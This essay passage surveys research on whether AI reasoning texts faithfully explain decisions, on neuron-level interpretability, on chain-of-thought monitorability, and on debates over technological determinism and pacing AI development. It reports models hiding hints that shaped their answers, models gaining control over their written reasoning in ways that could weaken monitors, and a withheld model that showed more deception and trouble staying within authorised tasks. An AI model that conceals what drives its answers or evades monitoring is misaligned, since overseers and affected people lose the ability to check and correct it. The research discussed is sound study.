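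The professor's opinion has the highest disclosure rate by keyword search and the second lowest by Claude Sonnet 4's assessment. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A text that mentions the professor and then argues for C on other grounds could pass the first test and fail the second. Young concluded that models disclose social pressure less often than rule-breaking, but the keyword figures do not support this.

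The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was larger. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but many may just have answered briefly, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer. The gap still matters to someone like the Finnish applicant, because a lender might show customers only the final answer.

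### Incomplete and unfaithful reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, objected that an explanation can leave out the hint and still be faithful in what it does include, because a short text cannot list everything that influenced a large calculation. They took cases that had failed the hint test and replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of the cases, and for one model in up to 60 per cent. Where the answer changed, the model had been using the text, even though the text did not mention the hint.

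They also found that a hint the model doesn't mention can influence its answer through its written reasoning. For instance, a professor's opinion that the answer is C might lead a model to write down only the arguments for C, which then lead it to answer C. A reader sees those arguments but not why the model left out the others.

To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava had models answer the same question many times and measured how often at least one of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, this figure was nearly 90 per cent for Google's gemma-3-4b-it and below 50 per cent for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in data tags or visual marks.

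This helps an auditor who can run a model 16 times, but not an applicant who gets one explanation. If each text has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A single reader would still miss the hint 87 per cent of the time. The distinction between an incomplete explanation and an unfaithful one may not matter much to that reader, or to the applicant in the hypothetical case where the bank left gender out of its reasons.

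Zaman and Srivastava's argument shows that the hint test detects influences the text leaves out but does not check whether the reasons in the text had any effect. Other researchers test this by planting an error in the reasoning and seeing whether the model follows it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and reports that the effect of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. The studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* similarly suggest that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right.

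### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All these tests treat the model as a black box. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's internal numbers do. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes the method Anthropic published in March 2025. Its researchers had already identified "features", groups of artificial neurons that correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They then traced how features affect one another on the way to an answer. For example, when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, they found the word "rabbit" active inside the model at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second.

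They also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates that the sum is about 92. Another computes that it ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. This method is correct and a good way to check the answer, but it is not the calculation the researchers had found. They suggested that the model had learned to explain sums from text where people explain them, but had to develop its own way of doing them during training.

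The mismatch did no harm here, because anyone can confirm that 36 and 59 make 95. But a model could also cite a lender's official criteria after using something else to reach its decision, and an applicant would have no comparable way to check. One traced example cannot show how often this happens. The tracing method also relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

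### People's reports of their own reasons

People make similar mistakes about themselves, as Minsky argued in 1982. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had already published experimental evidence for this in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977).

In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. The design is much like the hint test, and the result resembles one in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which describes models whose answers followed hints in the question while their output denied that there were any.

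Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part, and these outsiders guessed much the same reasons as the participants had given. The participants therefore seemed to rely on shared ideas about what normally causes a choice, not on special access to their own minds. The suggested explanation of Claude's answer about addition is similar, except that Claude learned the shared ideas from text.

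K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people's reports are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when someone asks them for reasons afterwards. A model's reasoning text differs from an explanation given on request in roughly the same way, although the reasoning text feeds directly into the model's answer, and a person's speech may not.

People who own or audit a model can check its individual explanations much more thoroughly than anyone can check a person's. A researcher can run the same application through a model twice, changing only the applicant's gender. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position had influenced shoppers as a group, but not that it had influenced any particular shopper, who might have picked the same pair anyway.

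### Whether single neurons are understandable

A more ambitious approach is to work out what every part of a network does. A neuron is a unit that calculates one number from its inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) judged that single neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second models to separate the concepts into features, including those that Anthropic used to study addition.

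On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition, an idea he had helped to develop, was mostly wrong. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says the neuron detects a V shape, which both have. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also fires for V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

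Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight language model, that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. He estimated that another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He warned that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give a neuron's weaker responses.

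In 2023 Cammarata counted only 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable. As thezvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything*, that figure is not directly comparable with the later one, because it came from an older model, GPT-2 XL, and used a different standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. When Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer tools, he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the improvement is real if one accepts his definition of a single meaning.

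Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested such descriptions more strictly, using the neurons of another Qwen model. At each step the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then used AI agents to write a short description of what makes a neuron fire. Given only a description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made the neuron fire.

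Random text is an easy comparison because few random passages mention Colorado, for example. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity predicted from its description, which restored 73 per cent of the maximum possible. The descriptions captured most, but not all, of what the neurons did when they fired strongly. The researchers also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

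Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic's fellows programme, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They used a tool called the J-lens. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude sviluppa uno spazio di lavoro simile al cervello umano*, it calculates how much a piece of internal activity raises or lowers the chance that the model will produce each word later on. When a model has to give the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the J-lens detects "Mars" inside it well before the answer "red" appears.

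One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

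Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed by Cammarata's essay. According to IBTimes UK, he did not think it changed the big picture much, and he thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose. Hindustan Times reports that he was also concerned that a neuron might have a different role in combination with others, so explaining each one would not guarantee a complete account of the model. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs and far more groups of three or more. Minsky's courts had the same difficulty, even though their rules were easy to read one at a time.

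*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the LessWrong user testingthewaters, adds the objection that the results depend on which texts researchers study. Models cause most concern when they behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, which an ordinary sample of text may not contain. Outsiders also cannot tell how well the methods would work on leading companies' unreleased designs.

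Partial understanding of a model can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. The neurons were usually less accurate than specially trained classifiers at recognising harmful text. So far the work has mostly helped specialists with access to a model's weights, and it does not yet give a refused applicant an explanation of the decision.

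### The argument over readable reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that if nobody can fully explain a model's internals, its reasoning text may be the best evidence available, even when incomplete. They wrote that AI systems which reason in human language give people a chance to look for signs of an intention to misbehave. They accepted that such monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, and recommended it alongside other methods.

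A model's stated reasons can be useful for monitoring even when they are too incomplete to explain a decision. An applicant needs to know the factors that decided the case, but a monitor only has to notice something that calls for a closer look. If a lender's model writes "the applicant lives in a remote village, so the risk is high", an inspector has grounds to investigate, even if the text leaves out three other factors.

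Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile because developers' decisions could remove it. When a problem is hard enough that a model must write down intermediate steps, as in the multiplication example, those steps are likely to be informative. A later model that can solve the same problem internally would not need to write them down. Developers could also train a model in ways that change what it writes without changing how it reaches its answers.

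In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. This was reassuring because text that a model cannot easily alter on request is more likely to be a by-product of its actual work. But GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, followed such instructions far more often than OpenAI's earlier models, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

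In November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes by measuring how much models could do without written reasoning and how well they could control the reasoning they wrote. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they were better at predicting text, could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, could increase control, as could training on text written by other models. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

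*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) presents further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. If so, the risk comes partly from ordinary progress, because better text prediction is one of developers' main aims.

Neither measurement shows directly that a monitor will fail. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write useful reasoning. Inc. Russia notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. It also reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power.

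Training may also restore some of the lost ability to monitor models through their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, for example because developers had trained them to write less. Monitoring improved in all three.

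However, the reward does not guarantee a faithful explanation. If a lender's model writes that a man's income is too low and then refuses him the loan, the reasoning predicts the refusal perfectly, even if the model would have approved a woman with the same income.

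## Whether opaque automation is inevitable, 1980 to 2026

OpenAI's researchers expect AI models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. If nobody can slow or redirect that progress, people will have to live with opaque systems whatever they decide about explanation and trust. Technological determinism seems to imply that nobody can, but people use the term for several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

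### What people mean by determinism

The economist Robert Heilbroner defended two of these claims, with qualifications, in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967). One is that technologies appear in a fixed sequence because each depends on earlier ones, so steam mills had to come after hand mills. As evidence, he pointed out that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that hardly anyone invents something far ahead of existing knowledge. The other claim is that a technology fixes social outcomes; a steam mill, for example, requires workers who keep regular hours under supervision.

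Either claim could be true without the other. France and Italy both had access to nuclear physics after the Second World War, but France eventually got most of its electricity from reactors, while Italy shut all of its reactors down. Physicists had to discover fission before anyone could build a reactor, but the discovery did not determine how many reactors a country would build.

The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a weaker claim, that technologies gain momentum. People can steer a technology fairly easily while it is young, but later so much money, skill and habit depends on it that changing course becomes expensive. One of his examples was the German chemical firm BASF, which learned to make ammonia under high pressure and expanded production during the First World War. After the war, it looked for other uses for its costly equipment and specialist engineers, and eventually made petrol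 from coal. Momentum makes some futures more likely, but people can still choose another if they are willing to pay for the change.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in 1990 that "determinism" should refer only to the claim that, given the past and the laws of nature, society can develop in only one way. He thought people often confuse this with unforeseen consequences, like those of the snowmobile for the Skolt herders, or with a habit of putting efficiency above everything else. Neither shows that events had to turn out as they did, since people can look further ahead or change what they value.

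### Do artifacts have politics?

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, first published in 1980, Winner (1986) argued that technologies can embody arrangements of power and that a design sometimes settles a dispute. In the 1880s the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II was fighting a union of skilled moulders, and he spent about $500,000 on new machines for his foundry. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had destroyed the union.

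Winner's most famous example was about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. He wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building, had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people away from Jones Beach. Winner took this account from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that Caro's account of the motive rested on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured some of the bridges and inferred the reason. American parkways generally excluded buses and other commercial vehicles anyway, and people could reach the Long Island beaches by other routes. Open's *Politics of Things* mentions timetables that show a bus service to the beach.

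Joerges only partly cleared Moses, accepting that Moses had vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach and had supported policies that left racial inequality in place. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) also denied that his own version was definitive and said he had deliberately chosen historians who were kinder to Moses.

The bridges are therefore poor evidence that a designer used them to keep people off a beach, but better evidence of momentum, the tendency of infrastructure to become hard to change once it is built. Officials could quickly repeal a ban on buses, but whatever Moses had intended, they would still have to raise 200 bridges to let the buses through.

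In any case, Winner's argument doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. He also described buildings that shut out disabled people because nobody had thought about them. Another of his examples was the mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, and he knew of nobody who thought its effects were the result of a plot. The harvester cut costs by $5 to $7 a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by one estimate the machine had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s.

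People could have built or arranged these technologies differently, but Winner thought that others leave less choice. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, even in a democracy. Solar power suits local control better than nuclear power does, but does not guarantee it. He warned that people often overstate such requirements. Once a system is running, they can dismiss any appeal to justice or equality as "no way to run a railroad".

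The same distinction applies to opaque AI. A lender that keeps its formula secret does so by choice, since it could publish the formula. Large neural networks are hard to read, for now, because of how the technology works, so a lender that wants to avoid this difficulty has to use another kind of model. The cost of training the largest models favours a few rich companies, but it doesn't force them to keep their models secret, and some developers publish their models' weights.

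Winner also separated the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design. The historian David Noble had compared two ways of automating machine tools, both using similar electronics. In one, a machinist made a part while the machine recorded the movements, and in the other, programmers wrote the instructions away from the shop floor. Both automated the work but left the machinist with very different amounts of control. Someone who thinks automated lending is inevitable can still ask whether applicants will be able to see and challenge their scores.

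### What should people look for in the box?

In the 1980s a group of sociologists developed social constructivism, which explains a technology through the people who argued over it. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the approach in 1984 in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, using the bicycle as an example. Many young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it unsafe. Air-filled tyres began as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them started winning. The groups agreed on what a good bicycle was only after that.

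Constructivists call a technology a black box once people stop arguing about what is in it. They open the box by recovering those arguments. Brey explains in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that many constructivists also refuse to say that a design won because it really worked better, since the rival groups disagreed about what "better" meant.

This is a good defence against the fixed-sequence claim because it shows choices that later generations have forgotten. But in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), Winner complained that constructivists explained how people had made a technology and neglected its effects on others. He also thought that they missed people who had never had a say, because they studied the groups that had taken part in the argument. They looked too little at deeper cultural and economic causes, he argued, and avoided judging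 whether a technology was good. AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* quotes him calling the box they had opened "a remarkably hollow one".

Brey thought most of these objections concerned the narrow scope of constructivist research. Only the complaint about deeper causes challenged its method, because it implied that the explanations might be wrong. He found that constructivists had since paid more attention to consequences, excluded groups and politics. But he saw no convincing evidence that their studies systematically helped weaker groups, and powerful organisations had used such studies too.

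A regulator deciding whether to allow a system has to consider the ethics of its use, whereas a historian studying how the bicycle got its tyres can reasonably leave the ethics of cycling to others. In the Finnish case, the list of points explained the refusal, but the tribunal still had to decide whether the lender could use it. Even a perfect account of a model's computation would not show what happens to a village where hardly anyone can borrow, so people still need to examine effects outside the model and decide which ones they will accept.

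Winner (2021) returned to the question of who should decide in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, his lecture on receiving the Bernal Prize, the main award in science and technology studies. He describes the Office of Technology Assessment, which the United States created in 1972 to advise Congress on new technologies. The office supported hundreds of studies but never let ordinary citizens take much part. At the meetings Winner attended, people from business sat around the experts and generally argued that Congress should not limit their companies' plans. Republicans ended the office's funding after they won Congress in 1994.

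Winner proposed reviving the office with a citizens' council, perhaps chosen at random, in each of the 435 congressional districts. A year later, he wrote that his hopes seemed more remote than ever. He admitted that the office had never had much influence, so its history does not show that such a body could redirect a major technology. Still, the United States chose to stop asking some of these questions in an organised way, while several European countries kept similar offices.

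### The case that full automation will come

The startup Mechanize aims to automate all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that social media users attacked its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu when he announced this goal in April 2025. That October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argued in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that the company was only hastening automation that would happen without it.

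Barnett and colleagues first argued that technologies emerge in a fixed sequence. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency and monumental stone buildings. Barnett and colleagues concluded from such cases that people discover the "tech tree", the order in which technologies become possible, rather than design it.

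They then argued that people cannot refuse a technology that gives its users a large and quick advantage. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, so several countries built them. They did not count human cloning as a counterexample, because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and people have had the option for only about one generation.

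Finally, they argued that AI which replaces workers will outcompete AI which only assists them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a company with robots could clean a thousand at once without any workers. They thought the same applied to nearly every job.

The examples of simultaneous discovery show that these inventions did not depend on one inventor. They are weaker evidence that technology follows its own course regardless of society, because Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial countries with trained chemists and buyers for cheap aluminium. The list also includes only things that somebody invented, so it cannot show how many possible technologies nobody pursued. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on small figures but did not use carts. *No True Scotland* collects other surprising differences between premodern societies and suggests that technology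 can develop in more workable ways than people assume, but it leaves open how far this applies to modern technology.

The argument about competition is better. A firm that does the same work at a tenth of the cost will usually take its rivals' customers, unless a law or the customers prevent it. But nuclear weapons are an awkward example for Barnett and colleagues. Only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them, so political decisions have greatly affected who has them.

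Their reply about cloning also makes the theory hard to test, because if people refrain from using a technology for thirty years, someone can always say that thirty years was too short. Even if machines will do all the work, as the theory predicts, it does not follow that they must be opaque. Companies could compete under a rule requiring reasons for every automated refusal, just as they compete under tax law.

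### The case that it will be good

Barnett and colleagues also made a strong case for optimism about full automation, which they expected to bring enormous wealth, medical cures and perhaps an end to chronic pain. If they are right about the cures, people would die because of delays to automation. About 60 million people die each year, so if automation led to treatments that could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million more deaths.

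However, the essay lists the benefits in detail and barely describes the harms. The tomato harvester made tomatoes cheaper but put thousands of people out of work. McCormick's moulders could bargain because his foundry needed their skill. If no employer needs anybody, people will need another way to secure a share of the wealth. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since the essay ends with an invitation for engineers to apply for jobs.

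The essay does not discuss whether anyone will understand the systems that do all this work. A week later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did discuss this in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He wrote that signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems came from something complex inside them that people could neither fully explain nor predict, and that this was very scary. People who are optimistic that AI will deliver cures can share his fear, because a system that nobody can predict may not deliver them.

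### Replies to the inevitability argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected technological determinism in "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They distinguished between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of organisations adopting those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work as well as replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread at a similar pace, which they thought would give institutions time to adapt. They also expected more people to be employed to control AI.

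Barnett and colleagues could accept the delay and still predict the same outcome. They allowed that people might postpone or regulate a technology, but they treated postponement as unimportant. On Hughes's account it matters, because people can change a system most easily in its early years, so an extra decade might alter the outcome.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, replied directly to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He argued that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, a practice called differential development. This could work even if every technology eventually arrives. For example, tools for reading neural networks would be more useful if they came before the networks for which they are most needed. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

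In May 2026 the historian G. Pascal Zachary criticised how politicians talk about AI, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* His main example was Senator Bernie Sanders, who described AI as a force acting on Americans and then proposed a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the rich to cope with it. Zachary objected that such talk reduces people to building "guardrails" around something they might have designed differently. He also noted that warnings can start races. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter about a possible German atomic bomb led to the American one, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build its own.

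Zachary's description fits Sanders less well now. *Reason* reported that in September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, but its sponsors are treating the existence of a technology as something Congress can decide.

### The pacing debate of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter counts against the idea that people in the industry have stopped valuing anything except speed, a habit Bimber distinguished from true determinism. But it partly supports Mechanize's account of competition. There is a good reason to ask for an international effort, because a company that slows down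 alone may only lose its customers, and a limit that binds every company would change that incentive.

OpenAI did hold back one model voluntarily. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is evidence against the claim that companies must release whatever they can build. It barely weakens the fixed-sequence claim, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

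That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each generation of models took six months and the wait added three, four generations would take three years instead of two. The models might still arrive in the same order, but people would have an extra year to examine them.

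The objections came from opposite sides. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Expensive rules can protect large firms from smaller rivals, but that would be a reason to change the rules, not proof that the risks are imaginary. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Amodei could reply that he wants everyone to slow down together, but critics cannot test that until a binding limit exists.

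Companies also disagree about what to limit. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. These problems of measurement and agreement make the pace of development harder to control, but they do not make control impossible. The proposals show that people can imagine slowing down, but none has become law so far, so they do not show that governments can make it happen.

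Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. According to The Next Web, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, mostly on data centres and including leases of up to 30 years. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. This is strong evidence of momentum, and investors, builders and employees now stand to lose a great deal if development slows.

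Both sides of the automation argument can also point to results. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, up from a best score of 2.5 per cent a little over a year earlier. Mechanize predicted this kind of progress. Adoption has been slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. *Fortune* reported in December that a quarter of American businesses use AI, and a Gallup survey found that 16 per cent of employees use it at work every day.

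Neither result determines how opaque the systems will be. The new data centres could run models that write out their reasoning or models that do most of it internally. Developers can still choose designs that keep reasoning readable, but that choice will become more expensive as they build more products on models that lack it.
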